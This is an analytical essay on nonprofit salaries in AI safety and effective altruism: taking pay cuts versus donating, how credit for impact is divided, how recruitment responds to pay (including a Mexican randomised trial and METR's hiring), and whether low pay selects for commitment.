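A mortgage lender will look at Emma's actual salary and probably ignore the higher one she could have earned. She would also have less proof of her generosity. Under the rules in the IRS's *Topic no. 506, Charitable contributions*, a donor must get a written acknowledgment from the charity to deduct any gift of $250 or more. Someone on reduced pay has at most a letter from their employer. Kaufman imagined a journalist reporting that effective altruists who claimed to give away half their income had donated nothing. But a lower salary can help families qualify for college aid or other means-tested support.

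One reader thought that taking a pay cut early in a career would probably reduce later salaries, because people judge a worker's value partly by what they charge. Kaufman doubted that it would matter to someone like him, who could return to the technology industry and have companies bid against each other. A junior researcher without such a record faces a greater risk of lower pay later.

The biggest drawback of taking less pay may be losing the chance to change one's mind. If Emma takes $250,000 and saves part of it, she can give the money away later, when she knows more about which organisations are good. She can also live on it if she falls ill, or if she resigns because she thinks her employer is doing harm. She can do neither with pay she has given up. She could ask for her full salary from now on, but Kaufman worried that colleagues might see this as disloyal. He particularly did not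 want social pressure to push junior staff and people without savings into pay cuts. Another of Davies's readers advised people not to take a cut if there was even a small chance they would resent it later.

The pay a worker gives up may also stop being available over time. Kaufman describes a worker whose employer would pay $100,000 but who takes $75,000. A few years later, the worker thinks the job is worth $120,000 and would take $90,000. The worker now has to ask for a raise despite already being able to take more. But the employer has grown used to paying less and may no longer be willing to pay the full amount, or may have spent the difference elsewhere.

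### What counts towards a giving pledge

Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge at least 10% of their lifetime income to effective charities, counts forgone pay toward the pledge if it meets two conditions. Its staff explained them in a question-and-answer thread, Adams's *Ask Giving What We Can anything, all week*. First, the worker must believe that the money does at least as much good with the employer as it would with any other charity, after allowing for tax. Second, the worker must have been due to receive the money for the current job and be able to start receiving it again at any time. An employee whose contract specifies a salary can meet the second condition by telling the employer to pay only 90% of it.

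The rule excludes most of what people in AI safety call sacrifice. The engineer who gave up $170,000 a year to become a policy researcher can count none of it toward the pledge. Neither can someone who feels sure they could have negotiated a higher salary but never did. If a nonprofit pays everyone in Emma's role $175,000, she has nothing to count, however much she turned down elsewhere. The reason is partly practical, because Giving What We Can would otherwise have to judge what each member might have earned in a different career. One member protested that someone who turns down a job at double the pay to do useful work has already given up half their possible income. That may well be a greater sacrifice than the pledge asks for, but the pledge concerns income a person has or could have in their current job.

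The two conditions roughly match the second premise and the requirement that the original offer be real. Members are only encouraged to think about fungibility. The second condition also conflicts slightly with US tax law, because the more easily Emma can reclaim money she has already earned, the more it looks like income under her control. She can reduce this risk by ensuring that any return to full pay covers only future work.

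Luke Freeman of Giving What We Can said in 2023 that some of its staff, himself included, had chosen to accept less than their full salaries. The organisation still budgets for the full amounts, because it might have to replace these staff with people who want full pay. Treating the forgone pay as income also affects how cost-effective a charity appears.

### When each choice is better

Kaufman concluded in 2022 that a pay cut makes sense for most people who would otherwise donate to their employer or to an organisation competing for the same funding. The case is strongest at a nonprofit that is short of money and has no dominant funder ready to fill the gap. If the worker has enough savings to live on, the case is also stronger when they are paid less than $184,500, because a cut then saves the full payroll tax. A worker who meets these conditions but is unsure about the employer's future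 can agree to a cut one year at a time.

At a nonprofit whose budget Coefficient tops up, Emma should usually take the $250,000 and donate to something that Coefficient would not have funded. The charity she picks would need to do at least 15% more good with a dollar than leaving that dollar with her employer would. If leaving it there would only reduce the next grant from a funder with money to spare, 15% is easy to beat. If she has not yet found such a charity, she can save the money, though she has to trust herself to give it away later.

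## Who gets the credit for work done at reduced pay?

Suppose two AI safety nonprofits, Alder and Birch, each employ ten equally good researchers, who together produce ten evaluations of new AI models a year. Alder pays its researchers $200,000, which is what they could earn elsewhere. Birch's researchers could also earn $200,000 elsewhere but accept $150,000. Leaving aside other costs, an evaluation costs donors $200,000 at Alder and $150,000 at Birch. Donors get a third more evaluations per dollar from Birch, although each evaluation takes the same amount of skilled work at both nonprofits.

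Health economists face a similar problem with volunteers. People who hand out medicines for free are paid no wages, but *The unpaid time of volunteers* explains that they give up time they could have used for paid work or leisure. Economists therefore distinguish a programme's financial cost, the money spent, from its economic cost, which includes what people gave up. The economic cost of an evaluation is $200,000 at each group. At Birch, donors bear $150,000 and the researcher bears $50,000.

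### Counting forgone pay as a donation

In 2026 Christoph Hartmann, the founder of an AI productivity app, proposed that charities treat forgone pay as a donation when they estimate their cost-effectiveness. In his example, a charity saves one life with €3,000 of donations while its staff forgo €100 of pay. Hartmann gave the staff 3% of the credit by dividing 100 by 3,000. A reader pointed out that the total cost was €3,100, so the staff's share is 3.2%. This error matters more when salaries make up most of the budget. At Birch, Hartmann's method would give the researchers a third of the credit, though they supplied a quarter of the combined donations and forgone pay.

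Low pay can make a small charity look much more cost-effective than it is. Another reader described organisations with budgets of $300,000 to $500,000 whose two founders each take $30,000 to $40,000 instead of a market salary of $80,000 to $100,000. That saves $80,000 to $140,000, or roughly a quarter of costs. Cutting costs by a quarter raises results per dollar by a third, so a donor may choose the worse-run of two charities because its founders can afford to live on less.

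One charity founder told Hartmann that their organisation looked less cost-effective than a competitor whose founders paid themselves less. Hartmann fears that charities will keep cutting pay to compete, and thinks large donors should prevent this by requiring every charity to use market salaries in its cost-effectiveness estimates. A charity would only need to publish the total its staff would earn at market rates and the total they gave up, so individual salaries could stay private.

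Hartmann would also like charities to offer market salaries and let staff decide how much to give back, partly because forgone pay is taxed lightly. A reader objected that people tend to stick with defaults, as with organ donation and pensions, so staff would probably give back less than they now forgo. But a charity can adopt the accounting without changing anyone's pay.

### Does a worker on full pay contribute nothing?

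Hartmann argues that a nonprofit worker paid a competitive for-profit salary has no share in the impact, because the donors have paid for all of it. Hartmann also accepts the implication that if forgone pay is all that nonprofit workers contribute, those better suited to a company should work there and donate.

The argument confuses what a worker gives up with what happens because they took the job. Suppose Priya earns a full market salary of $200,000 at Alder, and her work is worth $500,000 a year to its donors. If the next-best candidate would do work worth $350,000 for the same pay, hiring Priya adds $150,000 a year. If Alder would otherwise leave the post empty, hiring her adds $300,000, which is the value of her work minus her salary. She gives up nothing in either case. If she left for a company and donated $100,000 a year, the donors' cause would be worse off.

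A worker can also make a real sacrifice but add very little. If the next candidate for a job at Birch is just as good and would accept the same $150,000, the person hired gives up $50,000 without changing what Birch achieves. The sacrifice may still do some good if the rejected candidate goes on to other useful work.

One of Hartmann's readers argued that staff who choose the work for its impact save donors money by keeping salaries down across the field, even if they earn as much as they would elsewhere. Suppose 100 nonprofit staff each earn $150,000, and half of them chose the work for its impact. If those 50 left the field, nonprofits might have to pay everyone $225,000 to replace them. The payroll would rise from $15 million to $22.5 million, so the 50 are saving donors $7.5 million, or $150,000 each. These numbers are invented, and half of the saving is money that the other 50 staff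 would have received for work they were doing anyway. Still, people who are willing to do a job make it cheaper to fill, and Hartmann's method doesn't count this.

Hartmann measured inputs because it is hard to know who would replace a worker. That is a fair reason to use forgone pay in a charity's accounts, but a poor one for telling well-paid staff that they make no difference.

### Three ways to divide the credit

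For example, a donor gives $150,000 for a single evaluation at Birch, and a researcher, Omar, forgoes $50,000 in salary to work on it. Nobody else would give the money or do the work.

Measured by input, the donor gets 75% of the credit and Omar gets 25%.

Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened when someone took part and what would have happened if they had not. If either the donor or Omar had not taken part, there would have been no evaluation, so each has a counterfactual impact of 100%, for a total of 200%.

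The Shapley value, from game theory, is what a person adds on average over every order in which the participants could join. If the donor joins first, nothing happens until Omar joins, so Omar adds the whole evaluation. If Omar joins first, the donor adds all of it, so averaging over the two orders gives each of them half the credit.

| Situation | Share by input | Counterfactual impact | Shapley value |
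|---|---|---|---|
| Omar takes $150,000 and nobody could replace him | Donor 75%, Omar 25% | 100% each | 50% each |
| Omar takes $200,000 and nobody could replace him | Donor 100%, Omar 0% | 100% each | 50% each |
| Omar takes $150,000 and two equally good people would have done the same | Donor 75%, Omar 25% | Donor 100%, Omar 0% | Donor 75%, Omar and the other two 8.3% each |

Omar's sacrifice affects only his share by input. The other two measures depend on how much the project needs him, which would be the same at a salary of $200,000.

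*Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) recommends the Shapley value because the shares always add up to the total and people who contribute equally get equal credit. It is the only formula that meets these conditions while also giving nothing to someone who never adds anything and allowing credit for separate projects to be added together. The 75% in the last row matches Sempere's example of an employer with three applicants who would otherwise be idle. With *n* such applicants, the employer gets *n*/(*n* + 1) of the credit. (Sempere guessed a formula that gives slightly lower values, and the post's figures for seven applicants are actually for six.) Strangely, the two people Birch did not hire get as much credit as Omar, who did the work.

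When several organisations make counterfactual claims about the same success, the claims can add up to more than the total impact. Joey (2018), in *Triple counting impact in EA*, compared the problem to the World Health Organization's statistics in the 1990s, when groups using different methods counted the same death two or three times. The founders of a new charity, the organisation that advised them and their first donors can all truthfully say that the charity would not exist without them. Someone at 80,000 Hours replied that the organisation rarely claimed more than 30% of the impact of a career change, because the person might have made the same change later anyway. If other organisations are as careful, their combined claims will seldom exceed the total impact.

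*The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert* (2018) argues that the individual claims are correct but adding them up is a mistake. The loss is one evaluation whether Omar withdraws alone or the donor withdraws too.

*Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026) retells an example that the philosopher Derek Parfit published in 1984. Four people can save 100 lives, but only if all four take part. One of them could instead save 50 people alone. That person's equal share of the joint rescue is 25 lives, so going alone looks better, but it would leave 50 more people dead. A researcher choosing between jobs should likewise compare what would happen in each case, regardless of how the credit would be shared.

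Sempere's best reply is about coordination. Two donors can jointly fund a project worth 15 units of good, or each fund a separate project worth 10. If each assumes that the other will support the joint project, both will support it and achieve a total of 15 instead of 20. Their Shapley values, 7.5 each for the joint project and 10 each for the separate ones, favour the separate projects. But if only one donor switches, the joint project fails and the total falls to 10. The donors therefore need to agree to switch together, and once they have, counterfactual reasoning also favours the separate projects.

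Maximising one's Shapley value can also lead to a worse choice. Suppose a donor can give $5,000 to a programme that will save three lives but that someone else will almost certainly fund, or to one that will save one life and has no other donor. A simple Shapley calculation credits the donor with one and a half lives for the first gift and one for the second, though only the second is likely to save anyone who would otherwise die. So the Shapley value is better suited to sharing out thanks or prize money afterwards than to choosing where to give or work.

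### Shares in a charity's impact

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has suggested letting donors and workers agree on how to split the credit, much as investors and employees agree on who owns a company. A charity would divide the credit for its impact into shares and issue new shares to donors in return for money. If it values its impact at $100 million and someone gives $500,000, the donor gets 0.5/100.5 of the credit, or about 0.5%, and everyone else's share shrinks slightly. A charity that sets a high value keeps more credit for its existing supporters and staff but will find it harder to raise money.

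Staff could also receive shares as part of their pay. If Omar got shares for the $50,000 he gave up, at the same price the donor paid, he would get one share for every three the donor got, the same split as dividing credit by input. But Birch could also give him shares for being hard to replace. Priya could get shares even if she earned a full market salary, so she would not end up with zero credit, as she does under Hartmann's method.

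Christiano wants the shares to add up to 100% because he thinks a project is worthwhile only if its impact can be divided in a way that satisfies everyone involved. Suppose the evaluation is worth $180,000. The donor could do $150,000 of good elsewhere, and Omar could do $50,000 of good by taking a better-paid job and donating the difference. Each might think joining is worthwhile, since $180,000 is more than either could achieve alone. But separately they would do $200,000 of good in total, so no division of the $180,000 can give both of them as much as they could achieve elsewhere. Anyone deciding whether a project should exist therefore needs to count what the staff give up as well as what donors pay.

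Christiano's related idea, the certificate of impact, can be sold after the work is done. Whoever does something good issues a certificate for it, and a buyer treats owning it as equivalent to having done the deed. Omar might keep a quarter of the certificate for his evaluation and sell it to a funder if the results proved important. Selling would turn his pay cut from a donation into an investment, possibly a profitable one. Christiano recognised that buyers might pay the going rate for good work that would have happened anyway.

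Christiano expected that a first experiment with shares would probably fail, and noted that nobody would have an outside incentive to be honest. One reader worried that staff would resent allocations they thought unfair. Outsiders also find the credit hard to divide. A supporter of Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong, asked whether a $3 million donation should earn 10% of the credit for Lightcone's work. One person answered that most of the credit should go to the staff because they were harder to replace than the money. Another replied that there are many discussion forums and conference centres.

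### Which cost should a donor use?

A donor with $1 million to give this year could pay for almost seven more evaluations at Birch or five at Alder, if Birch's new researchers also accept $150,000. In that case, the donor should prefer Birch. Under Hartmann's accounting, the two groups would be rated equally, which could lead the donor to buy fewer evaluations.

The advantage disappears if Birch has run out of people who will work for less. If its eleventh researcher wants $200,000 and Birch pays everyone the same, it must raise the other ten salaries by $50,000 each, so the hire costs $700,000. A donor should therefore ask what the next hire will cost, since the average cost of past work can be badly misleading. The donor should also ask how long the current staff can afford to work for reduced pay. A small charity whose founders live on $35,000 each may have to pay their successors $90,000.

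Donors should also consider what the staff would do otherwise. Hartmann imagines two animal charities that each save 1,000 chickens with €1,000, one by making social media campaigns with AI and the other by using volunteers. Hartmann would credit donors to the volunteer-run charity with perhaps only 500 chickens, so that donors support the AI charity and the volunteers move on to work that AI cannot do. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* suggests the opposite, arguing that paying a person $100 to deliver life-saving medicine is exactly as good as paying a robot $100 to do it. Hartmann is right if the volunteers would do something equally useful elsewhere, but if they would stay at home, the donor has no reason to prefer the AI charity. Similarly, if Birch's researchers would otherwise work for another safety group, funding Birch deprives that group of their work, a loss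 that donors may not notice.

A large funder planning to expand the whole field needs to know the full economic cost, because it can't assume that the next thousand researchers will accept the same pay as Birch's ten. A plan based on $150,000 salaries could run short of money or people.

But the full cost depends on which outside salary is used as the benchmark, and that is hard to settle in AI safety. The engineer who became a policy researcher on $130,000 implicitly donates $5,000 a year compared with private policy jobs, $170,000 compared with a technology company, and $370,000 compared with a frontier lab that would pay $500,000. Counting salary and donation together, a year of the engineer's work costs $135,000 by the lowest benchmark and $500,000 by the highest.

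Hartmann suggests using companies with a similar culture as the pay benchmark, so that charities are not compared with cut-throat banks. For technical safety researchers, those companies may be the frontier labs, which pay the most. But if a researcher's work at a lab would have made AI more dangerous, the world loses nothing when they turn the job down, however much the lab would have paid. A nonprofit that reports forgone pay should therefore name its benchmark and publish what it spent, so donors can substitute their own figure.

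## Does higher pay bring in more and better staff?

In 2022 the researcher Stefan Schubert published forum posts arguing that jobs in effective altruism should, on average, pay well. He expected higher pay to attract more and better applicants and make staff more productive, with gains that would outweigh the cost. He thought effective altruists respond to money much as other people do, perhaps more than they always admit. He also wanted funders to offer extra for the jobs that do the most good, because some jobs probably do far more good than others. Schubert described the posts as broad sketches and called for researchers, ideally economists, to collect data on how pay affects impact.

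### Whom could a raise attract?

*Considerations on Compensation*, an essay by a software engineer who donates to AI safety research, discusses whom a well-funded organisation might recruit by paying more. The most promising candidates already agree with the mission but earn to give. Some of them don't know that any nonprofits pay close to market salaries, and an organisation can reach them by publishing its pay. Others have children or a mortgage in the San Francisco Bay Area and could not maintain their current lifestyle on a typical nonprofit salary.

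A pay cut also leaves people with less to fall back on. For software engineers the loss may last, because most nonprofit jobs advance their careers less than jobs at well-paying technology companies. Suppose an engineer takes a $100,000 pay cut for five years, then returns to industry at $40,000 a year less than colleagues who stayed. Over the next 15 years, the engineer loses another $600,000, more than the $500,000 lost at the nonprofit. The essay makes an exception for groups that do large-scale machine learning research, since later employers value that experience as much as similar work at a company.

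Higher pay could also reach engineers who would care about the mission but have never heard of it. Engineers talk online about which employers pay best, so a nonprofit that matched Google's pay would get their attention. According to the essay, higher pay would probably have only a small effect on students, and none on people who know about the cause and reject it.

The essay has no numbers for any of these groups. A raise is also not always the cheapest way to attract them. For example, a nonprofit could reassure people who fear being left without work by promising a year's severance pay, which costs nothing unless it lays someone off.

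*A framework for thinking about the EA labor market* also suggests that many talented people would work for nonprofits if the pay were better. It cites a study of more than 27,000 US nonprofits, which found that chief executives' pay closely followed what similar-sized organisations paid and depended only modestly on performance. That gives ambitious managers a reason to go elsewhere, but it doesn't show how many of them higher pay would bring back.

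For a senior post, the quality of the person may matter more than the number of applicants. One forum commenter argued that if Coefficient refused to pay a general counsel more than $125,000, it would struggle to interest a corporate lawyer who could make $700,000, and it might get worse advice as a result.

### Should committed people need the money?

Michael Plant, who ran a small research charity called the Happier Lives Institute, found Schubert's argument odd. He would doubt that someone was serious about helping others if they promised excellent work but refused to work for less than $150,000. He thought such a person sounded more like a corporate lawyer. He said charities are known for paying less because the work is more rewarding in itself.

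Schubert asked how higher pay affects impact. He believed that it helps recruitment and harms commitment less than people often claim. A director can accept Plant's point about what a demand for money reveals and still hire the person making the demand if their work is good enough. The point counts against higher pay only if the people higher pay attracts do worse work or steer the organisation badly.

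Even a committed person might refuse a low salary. Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher who later joined METR, said he was basically dedicated to maximising his impact but gave several reasons he might turn down a job that paid far less than $150,000. A comfortable life was part of a bargain with himself that let him give everything to the work. Money also bought him time, for instance through meal delivery, and savings made it easier to take risks. He would suspect an employer that underpaid him of confusing sacrifice with impact, or of having trouble convincing funders. And if a charity where he would do less good paid more, he would have a financial incentive to work there instead.

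Plant's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that higher salaries at one organisation may just pull the better candidates away from others. He wanted evidence that higher pay brings in new people, and Schubert acknowledged that his own evidence was anecdotal.

### The price of one more hire

The elasticity of labour supply measures how strongly recruitment responds to pay. It is the percentage change in the number of people an employer can hire, divided by the percentage change in pay. If a 10% raise lets a nonprofit hire 20% more people, the elasticity is 2. If the same raise lets it hire only 1% more, the elasticity is 0.1.

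Suppose an AI safety nonprofit pays each of its 20 staff $200,000, and raising all salaries to $250,000 would let it hire four more people. Pay would rise by 25% and staff by 20%, so the elasticity is 0.8. The new hires would cost $1 million a year and the raises for existing staff another $1 million, so each extra hire would cost $500,000 a year, twice the new salary. If existing staff gave a fifth of their raise back to the nonprofit, the cost per extra hire would fall to $450,000.

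With no money given back, the general rule is:

cost of an extra hire = new salary + (old salary ÷ elasticity)

The nonprofit would save a lot if it could pay only the newcomers $250,000, but the existing staff would probably resent it. A commenter on LessWrong described another obstacle, which applies even if nobody cares about fairness. Workers can hide the lowest salary they would accept more easily than an organisation can hide what it is willing to pay. Once similar researchers know that it pays one person $250,000, they can ask for about the same.

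Schubert's idea of paying more for particular jobs is cheaper if the rest of the staff will tolerate it. If five of the 20 staff are security engineers, and a $50,000 raise for those five brings in two more, each extra engineer costs $375,000. Targeted raises are most useful for jobs that have few keen applicants.

A raise may also keep people who would otherwise leave. If one of the 20 would have resigned without it and the nonprofit could not have replaced them, the raise adds five people instead of four, at $440,000 each.

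Poaching, which worries Plant, would raise the cost of each person added to the field. Suppose two of the four new hires come from other AI safety groups, which cannot replace them. Those groups save $400,000 in salaries, so the field spends $1.6 million more and gains only two people, at $800,000 each. The moves might still do some good if the two are better suited to their new jobs.

Someone at 80,000 Hours was much less hopeful than Schubert. In a forum discussion when the movement's funders had money to spare, they guessed that doubling salaries might enlarge the talent pool by only about 10%. They said that many organisations already paid well and that money did not especially motivate the most committed people. They also considered a case in which a 20% raise brought in 10% more staff, but doubted that a raise of that size would be enough at 80,000 Hours. The table applies these guesses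 to the nonprofit with 20 staff.

| Assumption | New salary | Extra hires | Elasticity | Cost of each extra hire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling pay brings 10% more staff | $400,000 | 2 | 0.1 | $2.4 million |
| A 20% raise brings 10% more staff | $240,000 | 2 | 0.5 | $640,000 |
| A 25% raise brings 20% more staff | $250,000 | 4 | 0.8 | $500,000 |

### Is a hire worth that much?

Participants in the same discussion argued over an estimate that one more committed person in nonprofit work is worth $400,000 to $4 million in donations. The person from 80,000 Hours used $1 million a year as an illustration, a figure that already allowed for the organisation being able to hire someone else. At that value, it is worth spending $500,000 or $640,000 to gain an extra hire, but not $2.4 million.

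One sceptic thought the top of the range very unlikely, because an organisation that valued a hire at $4 million should be willing to double everyone's pay even on the most pessimistic guess in the table. But the person from 80,000 Hours fairly replied that someone can be worth far more than their salary without the employer making a mistake. If the elasticity is only 0.1, a nonprofit can pay $200,000 each to employees worth $2 million and still be right not to double their pay.

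Surveys have collected similar figures from leaders of effective altruist organisations, usually by asking how much in donations they would give up rather than lose a recent hire. The answers are weak evidence because nobody has to hand over the money. The question is also about someone the leader picked as the best available, whereas a raise brings in people who would not otherwise have joined, and they could be better or worse. Leaders who complain of a talent shortage also have an interest in making new staff sound valuable.

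Plant doubted that such figures were much use to someone running a small charity. He could spend only what was in his budget, and a hire with £1 million of impact would be worth more than four times that amount. Schubert replied that budgets are not fixed, and that funders should consider the value of staff when deciding how much to give.

Schubert's reply is stronger in late 2026 than it was in 2022 because funders now have money waiting to be spent. A nonprofit could ask its main funder whether it would pay $500,000 a year for one more person. A sensible funder would compare this with its other options, such as funding two and a half researchers at $200,000 each at another group, if that group could find them without raising its own pay.

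### How often does pay decide?

The person from 80,000 Hours also said that when people chose between it and other organisations, salary seemed to be a key factor probably less than 20% of the time. Other groups paying similar salaries appeared to have the same experience, though some groups paid much less, perhaps mistakenly.

An academic in the discussion thought this underrated how much money matters. If 90% of committed effective altruists were indifferent to pay between $50,000 and $200,000, then over 90% of the engineers, industry researchers and consultants among them should be giving away more than half their income, but far fewer do. They should also be nearly indifferent to pay when choosing jobs, but they are not. The academic expected higher salaries to improve the applicant pool and help organisations keep staff. A doctor in the same discussion pointed out that organisations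 had complained for years about not finding staff, as one would expect if they paid too little.

Like Johnston and Johnston's tax records, the 20% estimate leaves out engineers who saw the salary and never applied. Pay can also matter even if it decides only a small share of offers. If it decided one in ten, that would be two of every 20 offers, and two more hires would increase the staff of a 20-person nonprofit by 10%.

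Both sides expected higher pay to make existing staff only modestly more productive, and the academic guessed at a single-digit percentage gain. A 5% gain would be enough to cover a $50,000 raise for someone whose work is worth $1 million a year, but someone whose work is worth $300,000 would have to become about 17% more productive. Kwa's meal deliveries might save enough time to produce a 5% gain, at least for someone on a modest salary, but a 17% gain is hard to believe. Schubert's case for higher pay therefore depends mostly on recruitment and retention.

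### A randomised test in Mexico

Employers rarely vary pay at random, so it is hard to separate the effect of a higher salary from everything else that makes a job attractive. Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2013), in *Strengthening State Capabilities*, separated them with the help of Mexico's federal government, which in 2011 wanted to hire 350 community development agents for some of the country's poorest and most violent municipalities. The agents would find out which public services were lacking and work with local authorities to improve them.

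Recruiters advertised at colleges in 106 places. They offered 5,000 pesos a month (about $500 at the time) in 65 of them, chosen at random, and 3,750 pesos in the other 41. Recruiters asked callers where they had seen the advertisement, so that people could not easily seek out the higher offer. In all, 2,254 people came to a three-hour exam that tested reasoning, personality and interest in public service.

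Anyone who scored below 7 out of 12 on the reasoning test was ineligible. Recruiters then grouped the remaining candidates by salary and test score, and chose at random within each group whom to offer a job. This second lottery shows how pay affects acceptance when the employer has not hand-picked the candidates.

The higher salary brought in 26% more applicants. They were also better on average, according to the summary in J-PAL's *The Role of Financial Incentives in Recruiting Public Sector Employees*. Their reasoning scores were 0.19 standard deviations higher, so a typical applicant at the higher salary would outscore about 58% of those at the lower one. The higher-salary applicants had also earned 22% more in their previous jobs, were more likely to have professional experience, and were more conscientious and emotionally stable.

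Motivation for public service was also 0.09 standard deviations higher. The difference is small, and it comes from a questionnaire on which applicants for a government job had an incentive to sound public-spirited. The safest conclusion is that the raise did not noticeably reduce motivation.

In a simple model by Dal Bó and colleagues, a higher salary can raise or lower applicants' average motivation. People apply if the salary plus the personal value they place on public service is at least what they expect to get elsewhere. If ability and motivation are unrelated, a higher salary attracts abler people but lowers average motivation, because some who cared too little to apply before now find the job worthwhile. If the most motivated people also tend to have much better outside options, a low salary attracts people with little ability or motivation, and a raise brings in people with more of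 both. The Mexican results fit this second case, but AI safety might not, so the effect of pay on motivation there needs separate evidence.

Higher pay also made people much more likely to accept a job offer. About 43% of those offered the lower salary accepted, compared with 58% of those offered the higher one. Much of the difference arose because recruiters, who called back several weeks after the exam, could more easily reach candidates who had been promised more. Recruiters later offered 5,000 pesos to people who had turned down the lower salary, and some then accepted.

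Higher pay increased acceptance most for unattractive posts. At the lower salary, every extra ten kilometres from home reduced the acceptance rate by 2.7 percentage points, while at the higher salary distance made almost no difference. An AI safety group that requires people to move to Berkeley or London might likewise benefit more from raising salaries than one that allows remote work.

Since more people applied and more of them accepted, the two effects multiply. Raising pay by a third would let the government fill about 70% more posts, an elasticity of about 2.15. With that elasticity, the nonprofit with 20 staff could raise pay to $250,000 and hire about 11 more people. Each extra hire would cost roughly $343,000, well below the $500,000 in the earlier example.

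That figure may not apply to AI safety groups. The average applicant in Mexico had earned 4,276 pesos in their last job, so the higher salary turned a 12% pay cut into a 17% raise. An engineer who could earn $500,000 at a frontier lab would take a large pay cut at either $200,000 or $250,000. The Mexican government also had a much lower bar, since 83% of those who took the exam were eligible. A safety group that rejects nearly everyone needs more of the rare applicants it would hire, and higher pay could affect them quite differently.

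The experiment also leaves Plant's question about poaching open, because the higher salary attracted people who were more likely to have a job already, and some of them may have left other useful work. J-PAL notes that the researchers did not study whether the more able applicants did the job better once hired.

### METR's unfilled jobs

METR has tried something close to what Schubert recommended, and in 2026 it was still short of staff. *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (金融界, 2026), a Chinese account of a Business Insider report, describes a visit to METR's office in July. Beth Barnes, who founded METR after leaving OpenAI, said it could raise the money it needed, but the supply of talented people limited its growth. It had 35 staff, and Barnes would ideally have liked many times that number.

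The report put METR's top advertised salary at $503,000, which matches the range of $285,548 to $503,116 for a research post in METR's *Member of Technical Staff* (2026). Another METR job notice (2026) listed up to $428,581 for engineers who manage its computing systems and required at least eight years' experience. In late August, METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Cyberforensics* offered $402,048 to $578,583 for an investigator who would work inside frontier labs for weeks at a time after serious incidents. Even the bottom of that range is more than twice the most common salary Kidd found in nonprofits' tax returns for 2023.

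METR's *Careers* page describes its base salaries as competitive with those at top AI labs. METR also matches pension contributions of up to 8% of salary. Its president, Chris Painter, told Business Insider that pay was close to what companies offer but came without shares, so METR offers only part of what its candidates could earn at a frontier lab.

METR was already offering high salaries in 2024, when it advertised $180,000 to $420,000 for research engineers and up to $555,000 for another post. In March 2026 it listed $250,000 to $450,000 for its *Member of Technical Staff Research* post but said it was open to paying very experienced and exceptional researchers much more.

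METR's experience is good evidence that salaries of half a million dollars and willing donors do not guarantee enough good candidates, so a raise may not end a shortage within a year.

METR's apparent shortage of staff is weak evidence about how strongly recruitment responds to pay, because nobody knows whether it would employ 30 people or ten if it paid $200,000. Its ambitions have probably grown along with its funding and the demand for its work, and an employer that wants to be several times larger will feel short of people at almost any salary. An advertisement that stays up for months also doesn't prove that a job is unfilled, since one notice can serve for several hires.

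Some obstacles to hiring have little to do with pay. Few people have investigated major cyberattacks and also understand how labs train AI models. METR prefers technical staff to come to its Berkeley office three to five days a week, and candidates may have to complete tests, interviews and an in-person trial of about two days. Painter suggested that clear regulation of AI might persuade more company employees to join. If so, they are waiting for the work to have more influence, and a higher salary might not make them join much sooner.

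METR's hiring has also raised Plant's question of whether well-paying organisations add people to the field or move them around. In an exchange on LessWrong, Barnes said that only two or three of METR's current employees had been working full-time on technical AI safety when they joined, and that METR tracked such moves when hiring, with the aim of avoiding them. Another user disagreed, naming 14 staff members who had been involved in AI safety for years and would probably be working on something similar if METR did not exist. Barnes replied that many of them had never had a full-time technical safety job before joining. One, for example, came straight from university, and another from a doctorate in computer science. But Barnes accepted that the original wording had been an overstatement.

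Both could be right about the facts. Someone hired out of university isn't leaving another nonprofit, but might have joined one a month later. The effect on other nonprofits depends on the job each person would have taken instead, and so does how much of METR's spending on salaries adds to the field. METR and other nonprofits could easily learn a lot about this by asking everyone who receives an offer what else they are considering.

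## Does lower pay select for commitment?

Higher salaries attract more applicants, but critics worry that the additional applicants will be less committed. They argue that people who care about a nonprofit's mission will work for less than people who don't, so a modest salary filters out those who would come mainly for the money. If they are right, a nonprofit might do better to pay less even when its funders are willing to pay more.

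In this argument, a committed researcher is someone who cares about reducing the risks from AI for its own sake and acts on that concern when nobody is checking. The argument is only about who takes the job, so it doesn't depend on low pay making anyone work harder.

### When accepting low pay is informative

A costly signal is an act that reveals a trait because it is a greater sacrifice for people who lack the trait. Suppose every candidate for a research post could earn $250,000 elsewhere. Committed candidates would give up as much as $100,000 a year to work on the mission, and the others would give up as much as $20,000. Committed candidates will therefore accept $150,000 or more, and the others $230,000 or more. If the nonprofit offers $200,000, only committed candidates will accept. Everyone will accept $240,000, and nobody will accept $140,000.

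Economists call this screening when the employer sets terms that lead candidates to sort themselves, and signalling when a candidate volunteers the sacrifice, for instance by asking for less than the offer. Either way, the salary has to fall within the right range, which the employer can only guess. The filter also fails if candidates have different outside options, because an uncommitted candidate who could earn only $210,000 elsewhere would take the $200,000 job too.

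Handy and Katz (1998), in *The Wage Differential between Nonprofit Institutions and Corporations*, asked whether nonprofits could get "more by paying less". In their account, which *The Moral High Ground* (2007) summarises, a nonprofit combines lower cash pay with benefits specific to the institution, so that managers who care about its work select themselves. For example, instead of a $200,000 salary, an AI safety group could offer $150,000 and a $50,000 budget for the researcher's own safety experiments. A committed researcher might value the two offers equally. For someone who sees no value in the budget and wants a salary of at least $230,000, the change would widen the shortfall from $30,000 to $80,000. Free lunches wouldn't have this effect, because uncommitted researchers would value them too.

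Low pay may also reassure donors, who cannot watch a charity's staff at work. A commenter on Hartmann's *NGOs should account for this in cost-effectiveness calculations* was more willing to give when staff accepted lower pay because they believed in the cause. The commenter cited Marcus Abramovitch, who had given away 60% of his lifetime earnings and was managing a charitable fund without pay.

Besley and Ghatak, in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (2005), also conclude that committed workers can cost less, but for a different reason. In their model an employer wants a project to succeed and cannot observe effort, so it offers a bonus for success. A worker who cares about the project already has a reason to try, which means the employer can offer a smaller bonus. If the worker has no good outside offer and values success less than the employer does, the rule is:

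best bonus = (value of success to the employer − value of success to the worker) ÷ 2

Suppose success is worth $600,000 to a nonprofit. A worker would want $20,000 to make up for the effort needed for a 20% chance of success and $80,000 for a 40% chance, with the amount rising with the square of the chance. If the worker cares only about money, the nonprofit should offer a $300,000 bonus for success, and the project will succeed 30% of the time. If the worker personally values success at $200,000, the nonprofit should offer a $200,000 bonus, and the project will succeed 40% of the time.

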